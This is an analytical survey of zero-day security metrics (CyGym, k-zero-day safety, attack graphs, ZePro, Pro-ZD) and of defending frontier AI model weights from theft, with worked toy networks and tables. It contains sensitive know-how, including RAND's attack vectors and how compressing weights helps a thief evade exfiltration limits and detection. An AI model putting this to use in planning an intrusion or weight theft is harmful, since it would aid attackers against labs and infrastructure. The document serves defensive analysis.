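*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) represents the defender's ignorance as a probability distribution. Its simulator contains machines that do useful work, an attacker who explores and exploits them, and a defender who can scan, reset, update or disconnect them. Most defensive actions interrupt work, so the defender must weigh security against productivity.

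Both sides know the distribution the attacker's zero-days are drawn from, but only the attacker knows which ones it holds. The defender can also have a prior over N, the number it holds. Lanier and Vorobeychik consider this prior knowledge a mild requirement, since a defender with no information could treat all possible exploits as equally likely. That assumption may be reasonable for the choice of exploit, but it does not give a value for N, which differs greatly between a state and an amateur.

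Lanier and Vorobeychik applied the simulator to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that, according to US agencies, has been breaking into critical American infrastructure since at least 2021. The simulated network starts with ten devices, 40% of them already compromised. The attacker has one zero-day and one exploit that the defender also knows. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to approximate an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing only their own strategy.

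| Defender's strategy | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Learned equilibrium | 612 | −32 |
| Random actions | 645 | −73 |
| No defence | 954 | −108 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | 780 | −1,500 |

The fixed schedule was much worse for the defender than doing nothing. The defender's payoff was still −1,486 when nobody attacked, so nearly all of the loss came from the schedule itself. At least with these payoff values, a defender who fears unknown flaws can evidently lose more by resetting everything than by accepting some compromised machines.

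Lanier and Vorobeychik also varied the number of possible zero-days from which the attacker's one exploit was drawn. When the total number of flaws in the network stayed fixed, adding possible zero-days helped the defender, because the exploit was less likely to work on any given device. When the total grew with the number of possible zero-days, the attacker compromised more devices. Telling the defender which zero-day the attacker held helped most when there were few possibilities.

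The two models make different assumptions about what each side knows.

| | Sayed and colleagues | Lanier and Vorobeychik |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's knowledge of the zero-day | Where it might be | The probability of each possible exploit |
| Attacker's knowledge of the network | Complete from the start | None at first, gained by probing |
| Zero-days held in the tests | One | One |
| After the attacker uses it | Defender's plan stays the same | Defender knows the exploit |

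In CyGym, the defender learns about a zero-day as soon as the attacker uses it. This accounts for the loss of secrecy that may make a state hold back an exploit, but it exaggerates that loss, since Stuxnet went unreported for a year. Neither model lets the attacker buy or develop another exploit during the game.

CyGym's prior over N could represent a state better than the tests do. The table uses the populations from the earlier example to give the number of exploits an attacker holds for three products.

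| Zero-days held | Every attacker at 0.08 | Mixed population | Strong attackers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Only 18% of the strong attackers hold exactly one zero-day, so setting N to 1 describes them poorly. It also misleads a defender who has just seen a zero-day used, because it implies that the attacker has none left, whereas in the mixed population the discovery should make the defender expect more of them.

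## Have these measures been shown to predict real compromise?

The papers that introduced k, the diversity scores and the placeholder probabilities rely on worked cases and simulations and do not test the measures against real break-ins. They therefore don't show whether the measures can separate the networks that attackers get into from the ones they don't, as a useful measure of security should. Some computer scientists doubt that anyone can measure security against unknown flaws at all.

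### The case against measuring security

John McHugh's invited talk at QoP (2006), a workshop on security metrics, raised this doubt in its title, "Quality of Protection: Measuring the Unmeasurable?" As Wang and colleagues report the criticism, a metric that leaves out unknown flaws may rate one configuration above another when both are equally exposed to zero-day attacks. The criticism also holds that no metric can cover unknown flaws until every flaw has been fixed, when the metric would no longer be needed.

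Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, argues that software can't be rated for strength the way building materials are without a major change in technology. A wooden wall of a given thickness, with given insulation and plasterboard, has a fire rating of one hour, and a thicker one has a rating of two. All software has bugs, and in security software some of them will be security holes. Even a carefully audited program may contain a hole that an attacker can exploit very quickly, and nobody can measure how much effort a clever attacker needs to find it.

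Bellovin thinks adding layers of defence does not solve this. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it no longer hinders the attack on the next, so the total strength is at best the sum of the layers' strengths, each of which is very low. Layers can also interfere with each other and create new flaws. Bellovin would reconsider if software could close a hole behind the attacker, or if someone learned to combine layers so that their strength grew faster than their number.

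Bellovin's sum and the exponential fall in the chance of success that Wang and colleagues mention seem to conflict, but both can be right because Bellovin adds up effort while the exponential argument multiplies chances. If an attacker needs a year on average to produce an exploit for any product, raising k from 3 to 4 lengthens the work from three years to four. If an attacker can use only exploits already in stock, and holds each one independently with a probability of 0.08, the same change cuts the chance of success by a factor of 12.5. Bellovin's description fits a patient attacker with a budget better.

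At a NIST workshop on software metrics, Flater argued that the hard part is prediction, not measurement, and that calling one program five times as vulnerable as another is usually nonsense. Possession probabilities can be compared this way, but only because each is a forecast about a particular attacker, not a property of the program.

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveys work from 1981 to 2008 on expressing security in numbers, and classifies it by its assumptions and how it had been validated. For most methods, it was unclear whether they were valid for systems in use. Many of the assumptions came from other fields and had little evidence behind them in security. The exponential argument for k needs an assumption of this kind, that unknown flaws are independent. Verendel calls quantified security a weak hypothesis because nobody has properly tested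 it, not because anyone has refuted it.

Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that the hypothesis is too broad. He would also dispute that numbers can correctly represent health, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured. By that standard, k could be a poor measure of security and still be useful if administrators who use it suffer fewer break-ins. That claim about outcomes would also have to be tested.

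### Can a ranking be wrong?

Wang and colleagues reply to critics that they rank threats rather than quantify them, and that they treat all unknown flaws as equally likely. An administrator can then prefer Policy 2 to Policy 1 in the toy network without knowing how likely an attack is under either.

The reply holds for those two policies, and for a stronger reason than the count. Policy 2 only takes options away from the attacker, so every set of exploits that reaches host 2 under Policy 2 also works under Policy 1. An administrator could therefore tell, without calculating k, that Policy 2 can't be the riskier of the two, however likely the flaws are and however strongly they are correlated.

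The count matters more when each network has weaknesses that the other lacks. In that case, it can rank the networks in the wrong order even if all flaws are equally likely and independent. In the table, every program is a different product, and an exploit for any program in a layer gets the attacker through it. The 0.71 is the invented figure used earlier for a strong attacker.

| Network | k | Chance of compromise, each exploit at 0.08 | Each exploit at 0.71 |
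|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one program | 1 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Two layers, one program each | 2 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| Two layers, three programs each | 2 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Two layers, five programs each | 2 | 0.116 | 0.996 |

With five programs in each layer, the network with the higher k is riskier against both attackers. With three, it is safer against the weaker attacker but much riskier against the strong one. So ranking networks by k needs weaker assumptions than calculating a probability, but it still requires both equal likelihood and networks that offer the attacker roughly similar numbers of alternatives.

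### What a test would need

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated k in the field, which they attribute to a lack of data. A test would need records of attacks and details of the networks attacked, including host configurations, firewall rules and access policies. Both the attacks and the networks would have to be representative. They suggest adding k to an existing analysis tool and refining it through use.

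Testing these predictions also takes a lot of data. Suppose a method predicts that each of many similar networks has a yearly chance of compromise of at most p. Even if a tester sees no break-ins, they need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) network-years of observation to rule out a higher rate at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 36 network-years for a p of 0.08, 467 for 0.08² and about 5,850 for 0.08³. Networks that run the same products hardly count as separate trials, since one exploit could compromise them all. A year with no observed break-ins may also mean that nobody attacked the networks or that a break-in went undetected.

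Part of what k expresses is easier to test. If an asset has a k of 2, no single zero-day should be enough to reach it. A defender could give testers control of one service, as if they had used a zero-day, and see whether they can reach the asset from there. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. One success would therefore refute the count, while repeated failures would only make it more credible. This exercise would test the graph, but not the assumption that attackers seldom hold two exploits.

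### Exercises with human attackers

The closest evidence comes from exercises in which people attack networks built for the purpose. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compared 18 ways of combining the CVSS scores of a system's flaws with the time taken by 34 successful attacks in an international exercise with over 100 participants. CVSS scores alone did not accurately reflect the time to compromise. Measures that used more of the scores did better, so those based only on the worst flaw looked less promising than those that included every flaw.

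That is an indirect reason for caution about k, which is also based only on the attacker's easiest option. The comparison is loose, because Holm and colleagues studied scores for published flaws on individual systems, whereas k counts unknown flaws along a path. Their sample also contains only successful attacks, so it can provide evidence of what slowed an attacker down, but not of what would have kept one out.

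In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested an attack graph against observed attacks, and believed they were the first to do so. They used MulVAL to analyse 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, based on flaws listed by a commercial scanner. Two Swedish teams, one of defence researchers and one of military security specialists, then attacked the machines for 48 hours with public tools and exploits, and gained full control of 40.

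| MulVAL's prediction | Machines taken | Machines not taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can gain full control | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Attacker cannot gain full control | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to compromise a machine when MulVAL had ruled it out as when MulVAL had marked it as open to attack.

In all 34 cases, the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used. These flaws were public, but an attack graph built from the scanner's list omits them just as it omits zero-days. The result therefore supports the basic case for placeholders, because a graph built only from listed flaws omitted most of the attacks that worked. It can't show what probability a placeholder should have, or whether a network with a higher k is safer, since neither team used a zero-day.

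Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only 7 of the 34 predictions. For the other 27 machines, MulVAL modelled a remote exploit as giving the attacker an ordinary user's privileges, but these flaws gave full control immediately. In the toy network, the same modelling choice raises k under Policy 1 from 1 to 2, because privilege escalation counts as a separate step. Assuming that one exploit gives full control is more cautious, and it was correct in the exercise.

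When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws and counted any level of access as a compromise, MulVAL captured all 40 compromises, but it also flagged the vast majority of the machines that the teams never compromised. A graph built on worst-case assumptions throughout will miss few attacks but do little to help the defender predict where they will occur. k-zero-day safety is similarly pessimistic and could have the same weakness.

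The figures need qualifying because the machines were unusually out of date and the simulated users clicked every link and opened every attachment. The teams had only two days, so some of the 74 machines they failed to compromise may have been vulnerable. The scanner also missed one old Windows flaw that the teams used to compromise 24 machines, and this single omission accounts for much of the poor result.

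### Flaws that different products share

That Windows flaw also illustrates why k counts a reused exploit only once. The converse assumption, that different products have different flaws, is harder to justify. It fails when makers build the same component into their products. In December 2021, a flaw in the free logging library Log4j exposed many otherwise unrelated Java programs that included the library.

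Suppose the web server and ssh in the toy network share a library, and a flaw in the library would let an attacker into both. Under Policy 2, k then falls from 2 to 1. If the probability that the attacker has an exploit is 0.08 for each product and 0.02 for the library, the probability of reaching host 2 rises from 0.018 to 0.037. The library exploit is a quarter as likely as each of the others, but it more than doubles the risk because an attacker who has it doesn't need a second exploit.

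Both kinds of model can represent this. In the k-zero-day model, the analyst can mark the two exploits as not distinct. In a Bayesian attack graph, the analyst can give the library its own placeholder and link it to every product that contains it. But the analyst has to know what is inside each product, and Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the internal details of hosts out of their model. Li, Feng and Hankin's similarity score provides some of this information, but a shared component adds nothing to the score until someone publishes a flaw in it.

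### Reconstructing attacks and flagging connections

ZePro and Pro-ZD both aim at zero-day attacks and both come with experimental results, but neither set of results tests a forecast of compromise.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2018) built ZePro, described in *Using Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Identification of Zero-Day Attack Paths*, to work out which route an intruder has taken. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as reading a file or opening a connection. A program that reads an infected file may become infected itself, so the calls show how an infection could have spread. ZePro turns the calls into a Bayesian network, adding a new node each time a file, program or connection could have changed, which keeps the events in order and avoids loops.

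Each contact with an infected object passes the infection on with probability 0.9, and an object can become infected without contact with probability 0.0001. ZePro uses alerts from ordinary security sensors as evidence and can account for their error rates. It then keeps the nodes with an infection probability of at least 0.8, along with any nodes that link them, and presents these as the attack path.

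Sun and colleagues staged two versions of a three-step attack on a small test network, using published flaws in place of zero-days. In the first, ZePro reduced 143,120 system calls to a network of 1,853 nodes and returned a path containing 77 files, programs and connections, compared with 175 for their earlier system, Patrol. ZePro's path correctly included a file server where no sensor had raised an alert. These results are encouraging, but Sun and colleagues designed both versions of the attack themselves and give no accuracy rate.

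ZePro also depends on the sensors detecting something. With only one other piece of evidence, the probability for one object varied between 98% and 30% depending on whether a particular alert was true or false. With all the other evidence included, whether that alert was true made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers will rarely use a chain that consists entirely of zero-days and evades every sensor. Operation Triangulation came close to such a chain, although Kaspersky still detected it.

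The 0.9 is also a matter of judgement. In an earlier paper, *Towards Probabilistic Identification of Zero-day Attack Paths*, the researchers leave security experts to tune it from experience. Lowering it to 0.5 changes the probabilities considerably, and they suggest lowering the 0.8 threshold to compensate. Tuning by judgement may be good enough for picking out the most suspicious files, which only requires ranking them correctly, but it would not be good enough for a placeholder, whose value feeds directly into the estimated risk.

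ZePro calculates the chance that a file or program is infected, given the alerts. Even a perfect reconstruction of an attack would not measure how often attacks succeed, because ZePro could perform equally well whether attackers broke into one such network in ten or one in ten thousand.

In *Pro-ZD*, Basta, Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026) train a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a map of connections as input, to flag connections that would expose critical machines to a zero-day attack. The system aims to act before an attack by changing the firewall rules to block those connections. The data come from a law firm, a university and two synthetic networks. The last column shows the model's accuracy on a network other than the one it was trained on.

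| Network | Machines | Accuracy | Accuracy after training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller real network | 221 | 92% | 88% |
| Larger real network | 370 | 100% | 91–93% |
| First synthetic network | 864 | 97% | 98% |
| Second synthetic network | 865 | 99% | 98–99% |

The 92% does not match the detailed counts in the same paper, which show 337 correct answers out of 383, or 88%. By those counts, the model missed 45 of the 239 connections it should have flagged on the smaller real network.

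The more serious difficulty is that no attack took place, and the labels reflect what the organisations' administrators considered dangerous. An accuracy of 100% therefore means complete agreement with the administrators. If they overlooked a dangerous connection, the model was marked correct for overlooking it too.

The labels may also follow a fairly simple rule. On the larger real network, the part of the model that assesses routes to critical machines was right only 84% of the time, yet the model's final answers matched the labels perfectly. The model could apparently reproduce the labels from other features, such as how critical the machine at the end of the connection was. To test the system as a forecast, Basta and colleagues would have to leave the flagged connections open on a test network and see whether attackers used them more than the others.

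Such a test should include the connections that the system leaves alone. Basta and colleagues focus on connections that break an organisation's access rules and generally trust the others, but a zero-day attacker does not need to break those rules. In the toy network, host 1 may be allowed to log in to host 2 by ssh, and two of the three attack paths under Policy 2 end with that connection.

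## How far do these methods help with the theft of frontier AI model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anyone who steals its weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

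In an attack graph, the weights are an asset, like root on host 2 in the toy network. The problem is harder for weights because the likely attackers include states and because a thief has to reach a very large file and then get it out of the network.

### RAND's attackers and their zero-days

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) supplies the terms that much of the later work uses. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and defines five tiers of attacker by operational capacity (OC). The last two columns of the table show RAND's estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds, either by finding and exploiting individual zero-days or by having direct access to zero-days at scale.

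| Tier | People, time and budget | Individual zero-days | Zero-days at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 person, days, $1,000 | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 person, weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, months, $1 million | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | over 80% | 60–80% |
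| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | over 80% | over 80% |

Each of the five security levels matches a tier, so a system at SL3, for example, can likely stop an OC3 attacker. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

RAND interviewed 32 experts to get these scores, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government national security specialists. The researchers asked for scores, showed the experts a draft, and then held workshops to debate it. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The results are a rough consensus rather than calculated averages, and the researchers disregarded opinions that contradicted known cases. The scores are least certain for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that matter most here, because experts agreed less about them than about weaker attackers.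 Zero-days at scale were among the most disputed vectors.

These percentages would make poor placeholder probabilities. They assume an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and they combine the chance that a flaw exists with the attacker's ability and willingness to exploit it. That ability includes carrying out any attacks that have to come first, so multiplying the percentages along a path would count the early steps more than once.

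The scores also cover any zero-day that helps the attacker, whereas a placeholder needs the chance of a zero-day in one particular product. Suppose an attacker has a 0.8 chance of being able to exploit at least one of ten products, and that each product is equally likely to be exploitable, independently of the others. The chance for each product is then 1 − 0.2^(1/10), or about 0.15. On a path through four products, using 0.8 for each gives a 0.41 chance of success, while using 0.15 gives about 0.0005.

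The number of independent security layers in RAND's levels resembles k. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and justifies the four by pointing to attackers with large numbers of zero-days. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues that stacking defences reduces an attacker's chance of success exponentially. If an attacker had an independent 0.71 chance of getting through each layer, like the strong attacker in the earlier example, the chance of getting through all eight would be 0.06. It would be far higher for an attacker who tended to have exploits for either all the layers or none.

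### Work on the highest level since 2024

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that developers could build today. This design is feasible because it is limited to running trained models, with fixed software and limited connections. It also uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions limit its wider use.

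Training and research need more flexibility. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing both on a network with no external connections. Machines that handle the weights are in "weight enclaves", which run only approved code and have a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Links between sites must pass through at least two encryptors from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This raises k for each link from 1 to 2. The standard leaves open whether even several encryptors in series could protect a long-distance link against a state.

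Their acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, but contributing to a draft does not commit a company to meeting it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report that found neither AI laboratories nor existing data centres secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

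Anthropic has changed which insider threats it aims to protect against. In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, one of its tiers of protection, to exclude sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded insiders compromised by a state only if they were highly sophisticated. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the third version of the company's safety policy brought insider threats back into scope, and that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders including the chief executive.

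According to a summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic may be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and it cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible". The policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are weaker than promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, keeps its industry recommendations and its own safety roadmap in separate sections.

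Better AI hacking tools are also changing the threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, notes that the policy has no separate threat model for offensive cyber. The commentary still describes cyber as the largest driver of change in the report, including in the appendix on weight security.

### A weight store in five blocks

An invented network of five blocks is enough to show how k applies to weights. (A draft guideline from NIST contains a reference architecture for AI data centres that an analyst could use for a fuller diagram.) The blocks form a chain:

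internet → remote-access gateway → staff workstation → cluster controller → weight store

The gateway lets staff connect from home, and the controller assigns jobs to the AI chips. Each block can connect only to the next. The gateway, workstation, controller and store each expose one service. The four services are different products, and none has a published flaw. Breaking a service gives the attacker control of its machine. The asset is the ability to read the weights.

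An attacker starting from the internet needs a flaw in each of the four services, so k is 4. The table shows how k changes if the attacker starts further in, and if the gateway and controller share a software component with a flaw that gives access to both.

| Attacker's starting point | k, no shared component | k, gateway and controller share a component |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 4 | 3 |
| Stolen login for the gateway | 3 | 3 |
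| Control of a staff workstation | 2 | 2 |
| Account on the controller | 1 | 1 |
| Permission to read the weights | 0 | 0 |

The stolen login and the shared component each lower k by one, to 3, but together they lower it no further, because an attacker with the login doesn't need to break the gateway. Replacing the shared component would therefore help against an outsider but not against an insider or a thief with a staff login. An insider with a controller account needs only one flaw, however many products protect the route from the internet.

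The two model leaks that Nevo discussed in 2024 belong in the last row. Meta had given its Llama model to almost anyone who asked, and someone published it. An employee at a customer of the French AI company Mistral uploaded Mistral's Miqu model. Neither leak required an exploit, though they are weak evidence about well-defended weights because the companies weren't guarding these closely.

### Design changes that raise k, and those that buy time

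The next table applies one change at a time to the original network.

| Change | k from the internet | k from a workstation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Let the controller read the weights without a separate check | 3 | 1 |
| Run a second service on the controller | 4 | 2 |
| Open a backup service on the store to the gateway | 2 | 2 |
| Put the controller's job service in a virtual machine with no route to the store | 5 | 3 |
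| Disconnect the gateway from the internet | no path | 2 |
| Limit outgoing data from the store | 4 | 2 |
| Add alarms and decoys | 4 | 2 |

Removing a service can raise k a lot or not at all. The backup service lets the attacker bypass the workstation and controller, so closing it raises k from 2 to 4. Closing the second service on the controller leaves k at 4, although it gives the attacker one fewer product to try. The virtual machine raises k because the attacker has to break out of it before connecting to the store.

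Letting the controller read the weights may be the easiest of these mistakes to make, because the controller's jobs need them. It reduces the number of flaws an attacker needs by one from either starting point, and it would not appear in any list of vulnerabilities.

A limit on outgoing data leaves k unchanged because the attacker can still read the weights. What changes is the time the attacker needs to copy them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this race between copying and detection. If the defender has a chance *p* of noticing the theft each day and copying takes *T* days, then

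probability of escaping notice = (1 − p)^T

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the defender has a 0.01 chance of noticing the theft each day. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes under five hours, and the thief is almost certain to finish unnoticed. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 185 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed falls to 0.16. If the daily chance of detection is then doubled to 0.02, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed drops to about 0.02. Limiting the transfer speed and monitoring for theft therefore make each other more effective, but neither affects k.

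The paper's main point is that attackers can compress the weights before sending them. Compressing them to a tenth of their size would cut the copying time to about 19 days and raise the attackers' chance of success from 0.16 to 0.83. A defender should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file on disk. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave.

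k would reflect the limit if the analyst defined the asset as "a full copy of the weights outside the network within a week", instead of counting only the flaws on the way to the store. A limit enforced by software would then add one more product to break, raising k to 5. A hardware limit with no remotely accessible service would leave no path to the asset in the graph.

### The same network against a state

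The table covers an attack on the five-block network by the strong attacker from the earlier example, who has a 0.71 chance of holding an exploit for each product. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real laboratory. In each range, the lower figure applies if the attacker's chances of holding each exploit are independent, and the higher figure applies if the attacker holds either all the exploits or none. The last column is for an attacker who also has a year to develop the missing exploits, with a separate team for each product and an average of one exploit per team per year.

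| Starting point | k | Exploits in stock | After a year's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 4 | 0.25–0.71 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Stolen login for the gateway | 3 | 0.36–0.71 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Control of a staff workstation | 2 | 0.50–0.71 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Account on the controller | 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

As in the mixed-population example, the result depends mostly on assumptions about the attacker, which the graph cannot supply.

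A shared component makes a clear difference only at the lower end. If the attacker has a separate 0.71 chance of having an exploit for the component that the gateway and controller share, the figure for an internet attacker without preparation rises from 0.25 to 0.43. At the upper end it stays at 0.71, because that attacker has either all of the other exploits or none.

These figures can also be used to compare two defences against the internet attacker, whose range without either is 0.25–0.71. Adding the virtual machine raises k to 5 but changes the range only to 0.18–0.71. Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, with a 0.01 daily chance of detection, reduces the chance of a completed theft to 0.04–0.11. The limit helps more against this attacker because it still works when all the exploits succeed. If the thief can compress the weights tenfold, the range rises to 0.21–0.59 and most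 of the advantage disappears.

### Vectors that the graph leaves out

An attack graph of remote services can represent fewer than a third of RAND's 38 vectors as steps. For others, the analyst can only assume that the attack has worked and give the attacker a starting condition. The sorting below involves some judgement, since a few vectors fit more than one row.

| Place in the graph | RAND's vectors |
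|---|---|
| Step that the attacker takes (12) | Flaws with a patch, reported flaws without a full patch, individual zero-days, zero-days at scale, privilege escalation, code flaws in access control, encryption or authentication flaws in access control, misconfiguration, less secure copies, less secure login routes, flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that trigger code execution |
| Starting condition that the analyst assumes (15) | Social engineering, password cracking, exposed credentials, deliberate backdoors, secrets that undermine a protocol, compromised machine-learning supply chain, compromised equipment or services, compromised code or infrastructure, planted portable devices, physical access to devices elsewhere, bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, leverage over the organisation, access that the organisation approves |
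| No place (11) | Model extraction, model distillation, access to air-gapped networks, side channels, wiretaps, direct physical access, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, vendors with access to information |

These attack graphs don't represent model extraction and distillation, which copy a model through its answers without reaching the weight store. Side channels are unintended leaks, such as electromagnetic signals from a computer, that reveal information without any exploit of a remote service.

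The omissions matter much more for states than for amateurs. RAND gives all 11 vectors in the last row its lowest score for OC1 and OC2, but gives six of them a chance of at least 60% for OC5. Against a company with basic defences, it also gives 11 of the 15 starting conditions a chance above 80% for OC5. An analyst worried about OC5 should therefore not rely on the k of 4 for an attacker starting from the internet. It is more realistic to assume that the attacker starts with a compromised workstation or controller account, where k is 2 or 1.

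The graph can be misleading by itself. Disconnecting the gateway removes every path from the internet, so k is infinite. Yet RAND gives an OC5 attacker a 60–80% chance of gaining digital access to the network even with the air gap in place. Disconnection is still worthwhile, since the estimate is only 20–40% for OC4 and at most 20% for OC1 and OC2.

Some thefts might not need a flaw either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips do not prevent composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to extract data. Such an attack adds nothing to k, because every operation is permitted.

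The method is even less suitable for the research ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas and identifies 44 vectors. The study's participants rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every tier from OC1 to OC5. An employee can give away an idea in conversation but cannot memorise terabytes of weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

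### Comparing designs or judging attackers

No published estimate of the risk of weight theft appears to use an attack graph or a Bayesian network. The compression paper calculates the chance of copying the weights undetected and does not model how the attacker reaches them. The closest work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses Bayesian networks to estimate how AI changes the success of cyber attacks. It divides an attack into tactics, makes the success of each depend only on the one before, and multiplies the probabilities.

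Someone could build a model of weight theft in the same way, but it would have the same limitation. According to the misuse paper, its simplified network can estimate the overall chance of success but can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success in one tactic changes the chance of success in another. A defender who has just found an intruder on a workstation would need that kind of answer.

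Attack graphs are useful because they make designers compare options on the same assumptions. In the five-block network, the graph shows the danger of the backup service and the controller's standing access to the weights, even without any probabilities. A list of security measures could miss both, because each machine might pass its own checks. The graph also shows which connections the designer believes exist, so a reviewer can look for missing ones.

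The case for expert judgement is strongest for OC4 and OC5. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Such experts can consider secret cases when they score a vector, whereas a model built from public records would underestimate the risk. RAND also expects states to have methods that outside experts have not thought of, so modellers cannot add nodes for them.

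But expert judgement did not give a consistent answer either. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. With a graph, two such experts could at least find out whether they disagree about the attacker's exploits, the number of paths or the chance of detection.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, take another approach to protecting an AI data centre from a state. They start with the losses the owner must prevent, rather than with threats, and derive design constraints from them. For weights, one constraint might be that no connection can carry a full copy out within a month. A designer can test that constraint without knowing which exploits the attacker has.

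Attempts to break in provide evidence that graphs and interviews cannot provide. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and SL4 adds attempts to extract the weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible regime that includes independent penetration testing by the government, which could bring in testers with experience of the methods states use.

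Even a government team is unlikely to match 1,000 specialists working for years, so its failure would be little evidence about OC5. The exercise suggested earlier, in which testers start with control of one service, would be a more demanding test. In the five-block network, they could start on the controller and try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights. If they succeed before anyone notices, the last step and the limit on outgoing data need work, whatever the value of k measured from the internet.
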